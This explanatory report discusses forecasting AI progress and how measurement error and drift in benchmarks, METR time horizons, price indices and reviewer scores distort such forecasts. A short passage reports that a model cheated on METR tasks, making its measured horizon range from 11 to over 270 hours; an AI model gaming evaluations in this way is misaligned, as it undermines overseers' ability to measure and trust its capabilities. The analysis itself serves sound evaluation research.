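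The most accurate forecasts drew on many indicators. Yousuf and Feng kept the top 177 candidates, a third of the pool, before averaging, and kept 35 for the lasso. Their results support removing the least relevant series and combining the rest, and offer fairly little support for picking only a handful.

The 144 forecasts also provide less evidence than 144 independent forecasts would, because each covers six months and there are only 24 periods that do not overlap. The data came from one later compilation, not from the figures as first published, which can make forecasts look much more accurate, as the composite leading index shows. The best method for employment reduced the average absolute error by 23%, close to the 21% reduction in the root mean square error, so a few extreme months are unlikely to explain its advantage.

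A second test on American data also had mixed results. Rolla and Giovannelli (2022), in *The Forecasting Performance of Factor Models with Martingale Difference errors*, used 123 monthly series from 1959 to 2019. Their factors were combinations of these series whose expected value depends on the past, linearly or nonlinearly. They measured this dependence with a statistic closely related to distance covariance.

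For short-term forecasts, this method was about as accurate as a standard factor model based on ordinary covariances. It did better at medium and long horizons, but this depended on the rule for choosing how many factors to keep. Rolla and Giovannelli's rule tests the factors one at a time and stops at the first one that past data do not help predict. This rule worked better for output and employment, while an older rule that usually keeps fewer factors worked better for prices. A forecaster has to choose between such rules within each training period, because choosing the better one afterwards would be another form of hindsight.

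### Twenty indicators for electronic components

Technology forecasts offer a closer parallel to AI. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two electronic component distributors to follow 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They defined each capability's frontier as the best level reached so far by the top 1% of a year's products. They tried to predict whether the frontier would advance by more than about 26% from one recorded year to the next.

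The baseline used four variables from the frontier's own history, including its recent growth and the time since its last large advance. A second model added twenty indicators of the surrounding market, including competition between manufacturers, the number of products, changes in typical products, and advances in related capabilities. M'Hamdi and Jeong tested both models on each year from 2005 to 2023, fitting them only on earlier years. Each model made 2,393 predictions, and an advance occurred in 262 of those cases.

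Accuracy here is measured by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with an advance than to one without. Guessing would give 0.5. Adding the twenty indicators lowered the AUC by 0.042 on average (95% interval 0.015 to 0.074), and the AUC was lower in 15 of 19 years. Gradient boosting gave nearly the same result, so the linear form of the main model probably doesn't explain the drop.

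The probabilities also became less reliable. Advances occurred in 11% of cases where the larger model predicted a 20% to 30% chance, and in 10% of cases where it predicted 30% to 40%. The rate across all cases was 11%, so these higher predictions gave almost no information about where advances were more likely.

The baseline was not very good either. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an advance, 0 otherwise), was 0.0980, compared with 0.1048 for the larger model. Forecasting 11% for every case would have scored 0.0975. Nobody could have known that exact rate in 2005, but the comparison suggests that large advances were hard to predict from any of these variables.

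Small training sets and missing data may explain part of the failure. The earliest fits had as few as 55 observations for up to 24 variables. In 2016, one of the worst years, almost a third of the values for the added indicators were missing, compared with 11% in the training data. But leaving out the two worst years reduced the average loss only to 0.024, and its interval still excluded zero.

M'Hamdi and Jeong added all twenty indicators at once, without screening them, and used a penalty to shrink their weights. A few of the indicators might have helped on their own. The catalogues also lacked prices and sales quantities, which might be better signs of where manufacturers expect demand. The result is evidence against adding many plausible indicators to a short record, but two or three carefully chosen ones might still help.

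By following 204 capabilities instead of one, M'Hamdi and Jeong obtained thousands of predictions from 19 years of data. An AI forecaster could use a similar design to predict the yearly gains on dozens of benchmarks and test whether an indicator reduces the errors across all of them. The benchmarks would not be independent, because the same few models produce the best scores on most of them in any given year. M'Hamdi and Jeong dealt with this kind of dependence by treating each year as a single unit when they calculated the uncertainty. AI data would still provide only a few such units, but within each one the forecaster could check whether an indicator helped consistently across many benchmarks.

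## How does drifting measurement error change the choice and the forecast?

The tests described so far assume that recorded values are accurate. But a benchmark score can differ from the ability it is meant to measure because of luck, because the questions leaked into the AI model's training data, or because the testers changed their software. Random errors mostly make the measured relations between variables look weaker. Errors that grow or shrink over the years can do more damage because they can look like progress.

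### Random error that stays the same

Let $X$ be an indicator's true value and $W = X + U$ its recorded value. The error $U$ has a mean of zero and is unrelated to everything else. If the target is $Y = a + bX + e$, a regression of $Y$ on the recorded values gives the slope

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(W,Y)}{\text{Var}(W)} = \frac{b\,\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_U^2} = \lambda b$$

The error increases the variance in the denominator of the regression slope but doesn't change the covariance in the numerator, so the slope shrinks. The attenuation factor $\lambda$ is the share of the recorded variance that comes from the true values. According to *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), $\lambda$ is 0.90 if the error's standard deviation is a third of the true values', and 0.50 if the two are equal. Epidemiologists call this effect regression dilution, and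 *The Same Problem by Different Names* (2026) argues that it is the same as regression to the mean.

Random errors in the target add scatter but do not bias the slope. Errors in either variable reduce the correlation, multiplying it by the square root of that variable's $\lambda$. $\lambda$ also depends on how much the true values vary. The best models of a single year differ little in capability, so the same error lowers $\lambda$ more among them than across models from seven years.

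A similar result holds for curved relations. Once $X$ is known, $W$ adds no information about $Y$, because it differs from $X$ only by unrelated noise. Therefore

$$I(X;Y) = I(X,W;Y) = I(W;Y) + I(X;Y \mid W) \ge I(W;Y)$$

The term $I(X;Y \mid W)$ is the information that $X$ adds about $Y$ once $W$ is known, and it cannot be negative. Independent noise therefore cannot raise mutual information, whatever the shape of the relation between $X$ and $Y$.

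This can change which indicator a search selects. In the following invented example, all variables are normally distributed and only the indicators contain errors.

| Indicator | True correlation | $\lambda$ | Recorded correlation | True information (nats) | Recorded information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, badly measured | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Weaker, well measured | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

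Screening selects the weaker indicator, which is the right choice for a forecaster who will keep using the same noisy records. This does not mean that the stronger indicator matters less, because better measurement could more than triple its usable information.

For the same reason, a forecaster doesn't always need to correct the slope. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) points out that the shrunken slope gives the best linear prediction from the noisy variable. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, applying the corrected slope $b$ to noisy values doubles the part of the squared error that comes from measurement error. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024) notes that some studies avoid the problem by predicting from error-free values, which forecasters rarely have.

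Measurement error matters more when the equation has several predictors. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) explains that error in one predictor also biases the weights on the others. Granger's test is vulnerable to this bias because it relies on the target's past values, which also contain errors.

Nalatore, Rangarajan and Ding (2007), in *Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality*, simulated two series in which one drove the other. When they added heavy noise to the driver and a little to the driven series, the Granger causality test reversed the direction, because the driven series still contained traces of the driver's past that noise had obscured in the driver's own record. In their model, only noise in the driver could make the driven series falsely appear to lead.

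This could easily happen in AI data. If capability drives revenue, and companies record revenue more accurately than testers measure capability, past revenue will help predict measured capability. The forecast does improve, but the gain would shrink if testers measured capability better, and it doesn't mean that revenue raises capability.

Distance-correlation screening can be corrected for random error. *Iterated Feature Screening based on Distance Correlation for Ultrahigh-Dimensional Censored Data* (Chen, 2019) does this by dividing out the known factor by which normal noise multiplies a variable's characteristic function. In simulations with 400 observations and 2,000 candidates, screening the noisy values found three relevant candidates every time, as did screening the true values. A fourth candidate mattered only in combination with the others. Repeated screening found it in more than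 99% of runs if the regression between rounds allowed for measurement error, and in fewer than 1% if it didn't.

Chen gave every candidate the same error variance, so the noise could do little to change their order, but AI indicators differ widely in noise. The correction also magnifies sampling noise in the fine detail of the distribution, which would be a serious problem with 30 observations.

### When the target's score inflates

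*mecor* (2021), which describes a software package for correcting measurement error, uses a more general error model in which the recorded value has an offset and a scale as well as random noise. Drift means that one of these changes over time. Suppose the target truly grows by $g$ a year, but its recorded value also gains a spurious $\delta$ a year:

$$Y^*_t = Y_t + \delta t = a + (g+\delta)t + e_t$$

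The fitted growth rate is too high by exactly $\delta$. The residuals $e_t$ are the same as they would be without drift, so neither a residual plot nor the standard error of the slope reveals the drift.

If a time horizon truly doubles every 7 months, it doubles 1.71 times a year. If leaked tasks or more generous testing add 0.3 spurious doublings a year, the measured horizon doubles 2.01 times a year, or every 6.0 months. A forecaster who starts from a correct value of 10 hours and extrapolates the measured trend for three years predicts about 659 hours, while the true value would be about 353 hours. The forecast is too high by a factor of $2^{0.9}$, or 1.9. If the starting value already contained two years of this inflation, the factor would be 2.8.

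This drift would be hard to notice because it would take more than three years to add up to a factor of two, which is about the size of METR's error bars in each direction for a single model.

Inflation can also arise without any change in the test. A record of the frontier tracks the highest score so far, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. With two equally capable models, the higher score exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the measurement error; with ten, by 1.54. If more models of similar ability are tested each quarter, the recorded frontier rises even if capability stays the same.

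Score inflation also affects the choice of indicators, because any indicator that rises with time can help explain the spurious part of the target's growth. An indicator of how widely test questions circulate online might even improve forecasts of recorded scores on unseen data without improving forecasts of capability.

### When the indicator drifts

Now suppose the target is measured accurately but the indicator's measurements drift upward. Both truly rise by 1 unit a year, but the indicator's recorded value rises by 1.25. The regression gives a slope of 0.8 instead of 1, so each recorded gain of 1.25 produces a correct forecast gain of 1. The low slope cancels the inflated gains for as long as the drift continues.

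If the drift stops, the indicator rises by only 1 unit a year and the forecast by 0.8, which is 20% too slow. The error is worse if the publisher removes four years of accumulated inflation at once. The indicator then falls by 1 unit and the forecast by 0.8, equivalent to nearly ten months of progress, even though AI systems have not changed.

In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) tested changes of this kind in medical prediction models. They fitted each model to 2,000 simulated patients and tested it on another 2,000. When the measurement error was the same in both groups, the predicted risks remained accurate on average, no matter how noisy the measurements were.

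The study measured calibration with a slope that equals 1 when predictions are well calibrated. When measurements in the test group were noisier, the median slope fell to 0.38, which means the predicted risks were much too extreme. When measurements were more precise, it rose to 3.1, which means the predicted risks were much too cautious. Better measurement can therefore make a forecast worse until the forecaster refits the model. For example, if testers switch from one run per task to six, a model fitted to the old scores will respond too weakly to the new ones.

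Adding a constant to every measurement in the test group made the models overestimate the risk, but they ranked the patients just as well as before. A forecaster who checks only whether an indicator still ranks AI models correctly would miss this kind of shift.

### When two measures share a drift

Two unrelated quantities $X$ and $Y$ can look dependent if their records contain the same drift $D$. With $D$ unrelated to both, the correlation between the records is

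$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_X^2+\sigma_D^2)(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_D^2)}}$$

If all three variances are equal, this is 0.5. The shared drift might come from a harness that improves, human raters who become more lenient, or an AI judge whose developer updates it.

A more flexible dependence measure doesn't help, because the records really are dependent. An out-of-sample test doesn't help either if the drift continues into the test period. Removing a straight-line trend eliminates a steady drift but leaves part of one that happens in steps, such as when testers adopt new software for two benchmarks at once. If the drift is a single step halfway through the record, a quarter of its variance remains, and a larger share remains if the step is near either end. The best protection is to choose indicators and targets that different people measure with different questions and software.

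### When the spread of the error changes

The error can also become larger or smaller without any change in its average. Early models may have scores on only a few tests, and the best recent models may be close to a test's ceiling. An ordinary regression gives every observation the same weight, although the noisier ones carry less information. A better weight for observation $t$ is

$$w_t = \frac{1}{\sigma_e^2 + \tau_t^2}$$

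where $\tau_t^2$ is the variance of the target's measurement error and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the real scatter around the relation. Leaving out the real scatter exaggerates the difference between periods. If the error's standard deviation falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the real scatter has one of 0.3, the later observations deserve about 3.5 times the weight of the earlier ones, not nine times.

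When the indicator's measurement error changes, its relation to AI progress can appear to change too. If better testing raises $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.9, the fitted slope rises by 80%. A forecaster might conclude that the indicator has become more important when only the measurement has improved.

Differencing, the usual remedy for shared trends, makes random error worse. If the errors $v_t$ at different dates are independent with variance $\tau^2$, then

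$$\text{Var}(v_t - v_{t-1}) = \tau^2 + \tau^2 = 2\tau^2$$

The true changes usually vary much less than the levels. Suppose the variance is 4 for the levels, 0.1 for the true quarterly changes, and 0.1 for the errors. The attenuation factor is then $4/4.1 = 0.98$ for the levels but only $0.1/0.3 = 0.33$ for the quarterly changes. If successive true changes are independent, yearly changes have a variance of 0.4, giving an attenuation factor of $0.4/0.6 = 0.67$. However, using yearly changes leaves the forecaster with fewer separate changes to compare.

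Differencing turns a steady upward drift in measurement error into a constant, which doesn't affect the correlation between changes. But the constant remains in the average growth rate, so a forecast based on that rate is still too high.

### Corrections and what they need

| Correction | What it needs | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated measurements | Separate runs of the same system | Errors common to all the runs |
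| Errors-in-variables regression | The variance of the error | Drift in the average error |
| Simulation-extrapolation | The variance of the error and a curve to extrapolate | Drift in the average error |
| Anchor systems | Unchanged systems tested at both dates | Inflation that affects only new systems |
| State-space model with drift | A long record, plus anchors or an assumed drift rate | Drift that the anchors do not share |

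The simplest way to estimate error variance is to repeat the measurement. If testers run each model twice, half of the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the variance of the random error. Averaging the runs reduces this random error but not errors that the runs share, such as inflation from leaked questions.

**Errors-in-variables regression** uses the estimated variance to undo the attenuation. For one indicator, this means dividing the slope by $\lambda$. The correction removes bias but cannot restore the information lost to noise. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) gives an example from pregnancy care, where repeated blood pressure readings showed that about 60% of the variance of a single reading was real. Correcting for this raised the estimated relation with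 a measure of kidney function from 1.18 to 2.04, but widened the 95% interval from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23.

*Vector Autoregressive Models With Measurement Errors for Testing Ganger Causality* (Patriota, Sato and Blas Achic, 2009) presents a version of Granger's lead-lag test that accounts for measurement error. In the paper's simulations, the false positive rate stayed close to the intended rate even in small samples. The method assumes that the variance of the measurement error is already known.

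**Simulation-extrapolation**, which *Measurement errors in control risk regression* credits to Cook and Stefanski, takes an indirect approach. The forecaster adds extra noise to the data, observes how the estimate deteriorates, and extends the pattern back to zero noise:

1. Add random errors with half the variance of the original error, then with 1, 1.5 and 2 times that variance.
2. Repeat each step many times and average the resulting estimates.
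3. Fit a curve through the averages and extend it to the point where the total error would be zero.

If the true slope is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the estimate is 0.50 at first, 0.33 when the error variance doubles, and 0.25 when it triples. A quadratic curve through these three values gives 0.75 at zero error. This is closer to the true slope but still 25% too low, because the real curve rises more steeply than the quadratic as the error approaches zero.

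Nab and Groenwold found a similar bias in their simulations. The median bias was −19% for simulation-extrapolation and 0.8% for regression calibration, a form of errors-in-variables correction. But the mean squared errors were nearly equal, at 0.005 and 0.006, because the simulation-extrapolation estimates varied slightly less. Their smallest samples had 125 observations, several times as many as most AI forecasts can use.

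Simulation-extrapolation works with any estimate the forecaster can recalculate, including a dependence measure. *A double SIMEX approach for bivariate random-effects meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies* describes a version for errors in both variables. Researchers don't seem to know yet which correction works best for curved relations. In August 2026, Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues published the design of a blinded simulation study to compare these corrections (*Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling*).

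On AI data, the choice of correction can change the estimate substantially. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how fast the price of AI services fell at constant capability. The capability scores combined many benchmarks and had standard errors from 0.033 to 3.337. Treating the scores as exact gave a yearly fall of 0.89 in the logarithm of the price. Regression calibration, which pulls each score towards the average of models that entered the price data in the same month, gave 0.75. Pulling every score towards one overall average gave 0.63. Drawing 20 plausible values for each model's capability gave 0.51, but Zhu notes that this method weakens the estimated relation between capability and price because the draws are made without using prices.

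Testers can rerun the same AI models, called **anchor systems**, after the test or its software has changed. Because the models themselves haven't changed, the average change in their scores estimates the drift in the average error. If the errors in the scores are independent and each has standard deviation $\tau$, the estimate from $m$ anchors has a standard error of $\tau\sqrt{2/m}$.

For a time horizon with $\tau$ of half a doubling, four anchors give a standard error of 0.35 doublings. The drift in the earlier example adds 0.3 doublings a year, so four anchors could not reliably detect it after one year. After three years, the drift would total 0.9 doublings, about 2.5 standard errors. Models with downloadable weights make the best anchors, because a company can change the model behind an online service without changing the model's name.

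Training on leaked questions can inflate newer models' scores. Researchers can detect this only by using fresh questions or comparing benchmarks across generations of models, because testing old models alone won't show it. Zhu's data had ten benchmarks that linked older models to newer ones, and Zhu could make this comparison for nine. Six of the nine behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with leaks but doesn't prove that they happened.

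When Zhu dropped these six benchmarks, the models' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scores. But the estimated annual price decline shrank from 0.89 to 0.38 with the scores treated as exact, and from 0.75 to 0.35 with regression calibration. Spearman's correlation and xi use only ranks, so selecting indicators with them would have given much the same result with either set of scores. A forecast of how fast capability will grow depends on the distances between scores, which changed considerably.

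**State-space models** separate a hidden true value from its noisy record. A simple version with drift is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g + \eta_t, \qquad D_{t+1} = D_t + \delta, \qquad y_t = \theta_t + D_t + v_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is true capability, $D_t$ is the accumulated drift, $y_t$ is the recorded score, and $\eta_t$ and $v_t$ are random. The Kalman smoother, a standard algorithm, estimates the hidden path by giving more weight to accurate observations. Nalatore and colleagues used it and repeatedly re-estimated the model's parameters, which restored the correct direction in their simulations. They assumed that errors at different dates were unrelated, so their method does not correct drift.

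Even a model with an explicit drift term cannot estimate $\delta$ from the scores alone, because recorded growth averages $g + \delta$. True growth of 1.71 doublings a year with drift of 0.3 fits the scores as well as true growth of 2.01 with no drift. Anchors solve this because their true growth is zero. Without them, the forecaster has to assume a drift rate and should try several. A recorded doubling time of 6.0 months would mean a true one of 7.0 months if drift were +0.3 doublings a year, or 5.2 months if it were −0.3.

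### Five months of scores for a deployed agent

Zhang and Esposito (2026) used two of these corrections in *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper published in October. They studied an AI agent that interviews job candidates. From March to August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews in 14 batches. One reviewer scored part of every batch, and a second joined in May.

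The second reviewer scored interviews from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower on average. His arrival lowered the average score just as the agent was improving, so the raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers, the rise was 0.102 a month. Without the overlapping reviewer, nobody could have told whether lower scores came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent.

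They then used a state-space model to estimate how quickly an evaluation becomes outdated. If $P$ is the variance of the uncertainty at the last batch and $q$ is the variance of one week's movement that the company's log of software changes does not explain, the uncertainty after $h$ weeks has the variance

$$P + qh$$

The unexplained weekly movement had a standard deviation of 0.086. At that rate, the total uncertainty would reach 0.20 standard deviations after about five weeks, with a 95% interval of 1 to 21 weeks. The largest observed change around a software release was also 0.20, so after five weeks without new scores, the company could no longer tell whether a change of that size had occurred.

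The interval is wide because 14 batches provide little information about a variance. The movement also came in a few steps. Once the model allowed for a jump in late May that no release explained, the estimated weekly movement fell to zero, with an upper limit of 0.151. The five-week figure is therefore better evidence that large changes can happen unannounced than that scores become outdated at a steady rate.

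Some of this movement may have had causes other than measurement error. The agent's provider may have updated the underlying model, engineers may have changed settings outside the log, or the mix of candidates may have shifted. If both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, their scores would have looked the same as if the agent had improved. Zhang and Esposito therefore also examined support tickets, which do not depend on the reviewers. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems, which supports the finding that the agent improved but does not confirm by how much.

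## How much have the measures of AI capability drifted?

Public data on AI capability rarely contain overlaps like the one between Zhang and Esposito's two reviewers. No published study appears to have estimated the total drift in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in METR's time horizon, so a forecaster has to work from partial evidence.

### An audit of the public record

The most direct evidence comes from Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from training compute but found that too few systems had the necessary data. He turned the project into an audit of the public record up to 12 August 2026, covering 62 AI systems, twelve benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as model releases, test results and corrections. His counts imply this split:

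| Systems | Compute and time horizon | Compute only | Time horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

That leaves seven systems for relating training compute to the time horizon. The open-weight systems in the sample, whose weights anyone can download, all have a compute estimate, but METR has not measured any of them. Most of the closed systems lack a compute estimate, including all of those from 2026. Costa warns against treating the missing values as random, because disclosure of compute varies by company and year.

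He then checked whether time horizons kept the same scale when METR replaced version 1.0 of its task suite with version 1.1. Seven systems had a horizon $H$ on both versions, and for these he fitted

$$\log_2 H_{1.1} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 H_{1.0} + \varepsilon$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and does not change the growth rate. Costa's estimate is 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one system at a time gave values from 1.126 to 1.275. At the estimate of 1.206, one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of 7 months on version 1.0 would become 5.8 months on version 1.1, with a range of 5.0 to 6.9 months across the 95% interval.

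Version 1.1 doesn't necessarily exaggerate progress, since version 1.0 may have understated it. But a chart that combined old scores for old models with new scores for new ones would bend upwards where the two sets meet. METR's current chart avoids this, because all 26 systems with a time horizon in Costa's record have one from version 1.1. Forecasts fitted to the older values can't be applied to the new ones as easily.

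Costa used ordinary least squares, which treats the old horizons as exact. Noise in the old horizons would pull the slope down, and noise common to both versions would pull it towards 1, so the true slope is probably higher than 1.206 if it is above 1 at all. Sampling error is a bigger problem because the sample has only seven systems. With that few, the slope would have to differ from 1 by about 0.25 for there to be an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Costa estimates that METR would need to measure about 31 systems on both versions to detect a difference of 0.10, but only 26 systems have a time horizon at all. METR would need fewer systems if they differed more in capability. An undetected error of 0.10 would change a forecast of six doublings by a factor of 1.5.

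In a second comparison, the choice of scale changed the result. Six systems had scores on both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Costa found a slope of 1.312 with raw percentages and 1.984 with their logarithms. With logits, which undo the S-shaped curve used for the ECI, the slope was 0.976, with an interval from 0.793 to 1.159. Logits suit percentages because both 0 and 100 are hard limits, but probits do too, and they gave a slope of 1.043. Detecting a 10% departure here would require about 23 systems. Even then, the slope would be hard to interpret because MMLU-Pro has different questions, more answer options and heavier demands on reasoning.

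Costa reports that 52 of the 71 quantitative events in his record (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme, and only six came from peer-reviewed publications. The 73% seems to count each system twice, because 26 systems with both a 50% and an 80% horizon make exactly 52 events, and METR derives both horizons from one fitted curve. If each system counted once, METR's share would be 26 of 45, or 58%, which is still a majority. A fault in METR's tasks or human timings would affect all of these values, and Costa's record contains no second long-running programme that could reveal it.

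The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa chose the 62 systems partly because they had data that his forecast needed, so the percentages describe his sample and not AI systems in general. Selecting for available data should, if anything, overstate the overlap. AI companies' private records may be much fuller, but outside forecasters cannot use them.

### Corrections and continuing drift

If testers fix a fault in a measure and recompute all the old values, the record is consistent again, although anyone who fitted a statistical model to the old values has to refit it. Continuing drift adds error with each new AI model, so a single correction is not enough.

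METR's March 2026 correction was of the first kind. METR changed how it fitted its curves, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Because the correction lowered the horizons of recent models, it also slightly reduced the measured growth rate. If the recorded horizon had doubled six times in two years, removing a third of a doubling from the last value would lengthen the doubling time from 4.0 to 4.2 months.

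The uncertainty about a single model was much larger than this. The newsletter Natural 20 reported a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval that reached 98 hours. The 14.5-hour figure probably predates the correction, since METR's later figure is about 12 hours. According to another newsletter, Understanding AI, the upper limit was so high because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left too few failures to show where its abilities end.

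Cheating creates a larger uncertainty. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR did not consider the figures robust.

A fixed scoring rule would make the record more consistent, but its effect on scores could still change over time if newer models cheat more or less often than older ones. No rule is obviously neutral, either. Counting every cheat as a success credits the model with work it did not do, and counting it as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task without cheating.

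Faulty test questions can also cause drift, even if the questions never change. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct solutions in about 82 of the 500 problems. If no model can pass those 82 and they are otherwise as hard as the rest, a model able to solve 40% of all the problems would score about 33%, and one able to solve 95% would score about 79%. The error would grow from 7 to 16 percentage points as models improved, making progress look slower than it is. Leaked questions raise scores, and nobody knows the net effect.

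FrontierMath had faulty questions too. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores on the two versions can be compared only through models tested on both.

A test score can depend as much on the harness, the software that runs the model during the test, as on the model itself. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its test of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Both results date from the same day, so none of the 37-point gap is progress. The foundation treats the standard score as the like-for-like figure. A forecaster who added the higher score to a series of standard ones would mistake a difference in software for a leap in capability. The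 gap could also change from year to year if developers keep improving such software for each new model.

Indicators can also jump when their data source changes. In the first version of Zhu's price index for AI services, the log price at constant capability fell by 0.73 a year up to August 2026. The August prices came from live web pages, which listed many offers missing from the archived pages used for earlier months. The 203 models with prices in both July and August served as anchors. Their median price change was zero, which showed that the index's sharp fall in August came from the change of source. The revised index stops in July and falls by 0.51 a year.

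### Time horizons and task difficulty

A new analysis of the same data can change a measure as well. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve $f$ that all the models share. In their simpler version, the probability $p_j(t)$ that model $j$ succeeds at a task of human length $t$ follows

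$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the model's ability. Its 50% horizon is the length $t$ at which $f(\log_2 t)$ equals $\alpha_j/\beta$.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, even though they take people very different amounts of time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Suppose, for illustration, that $f$ rises only a quarter as fast in the flat part as elsewhere. An improvement that would double the horizon elsewhere would then multiply it by 16 in the flat part, which is enough to cross that whole part.

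Nguyen and Fithian checked the curve by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Both the simpler version and a fuller one, which also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, did better than a version of METR's method on all twelve accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. However, the data are not enough to establish an improvement for most individual models. The correction hardly affects the strongest current models, for which the old and new curves nearly coincide.

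Nguyen and Fithian's comparison of ability and time horizon is more useful to a forecaster. They put the abilities $\alpha_j$ on the scale of METR's published log horizons without passing them through the curve $f$, and the two series were almost identical ($R^2$ = 0.996). So METR's chart seems to be a good index of ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Extending the chart's line forecasts that ability. Converting the forecast into weeks or months of human work requires knowing $f$ for tasks much longer than any in the suite, and they see no reason for $f$ to stay straight there.

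They also found that repeated runs carry less information than their number suggests. If runs were independent, a model's attempts at a given task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, but in the data this happened in 83%. Going from one run to six therefore reduces random error by less than the usual formula predicts. More runs also cannot fix errors in the human times, which for 29% of the tasks were estimated by an expert instead of taken from timed successes.

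### Where capability scores are most precise

The spread of measurement error can also drift. Capability scores were most precise for the strongest models, though Zhu had expected the opposite because so many benchmarks are close to their ceiling. The median standard error was 0.187 for the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 for the most capable fifth. Newer models also had smaller errors: the median was 0.097 for 2026 releases, about half the 0.197 for 2024 releases.

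The main reason is that companies and leaderboards test strong models on more benchmarks. Zhu's analysis explained 13% of the variation in standard errors before accounting for the number of scores per model, and 69% after. With errors of these sizes, a typical model from 2026 should get at most about four times the weight of one from 2024.

By contrast, the time horizon's intervals widen as fewer tasks remain that are hard for the models, so a forecaster who uses both targets cannot apply the same set of weights to them. A small standard error also does not rule out inflation. On the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models in Zhu's data, the models' own developers reported 40% of the scores, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks. If developers tend to report favourable results, adding more of their scores would make an inflated value look more precise.

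### Has progress accelerated?

Drift at a constant rate makes progress look too fast, but it does not make progress appear to speed up. Suppose true growth rises from 10 points a year to 20, and drift adds 3 points a year throughout. The recorded rates are 13 and 23, so growth appears to increase by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. A false acceleration requires drift that begins or grows around the time of the supposed change, or a jump in the scores near that date.

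Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning code. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date, mainly by their errors in predicting the next six months.

For all but the WeirdML index, a single straight line predicted worse than curves that allow for acceleration. The best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test does not establish a precise growth rate. The evidence for acceleration held when Epoch AI adjusted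 for the frequency of releases, which can otherwise make progress look faster.

Although each forecast used only earlier scores, the test included some hindsight. Separating reasoning models from other models is obvious to an analyst in 2026, but a forecaster at the start of 2024 would have had no reason to try it. Epoch AI also cautions that the measures that show acceleration are mostly in mathematics and programming. Developers have concentrated on these areas because a computer can check the answers, which makes them convenient for training.

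The measures may share an artefact, in which case they don't confirm one another. The mathematics index and the ECI both include FrontierMath, and all the measures describe largely the same AI models. Benchmark designers also aim their tests at the best models of the day, so the tests change along with the models. The ECI's method can separate changes in the tests from changes in the models only by assuming that every benchmark has an S-shaped curve of the same form. Without that assumption, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. Acceleration depends on those distances, so stretching the upper end of the scale could create it without changing any model's rank.

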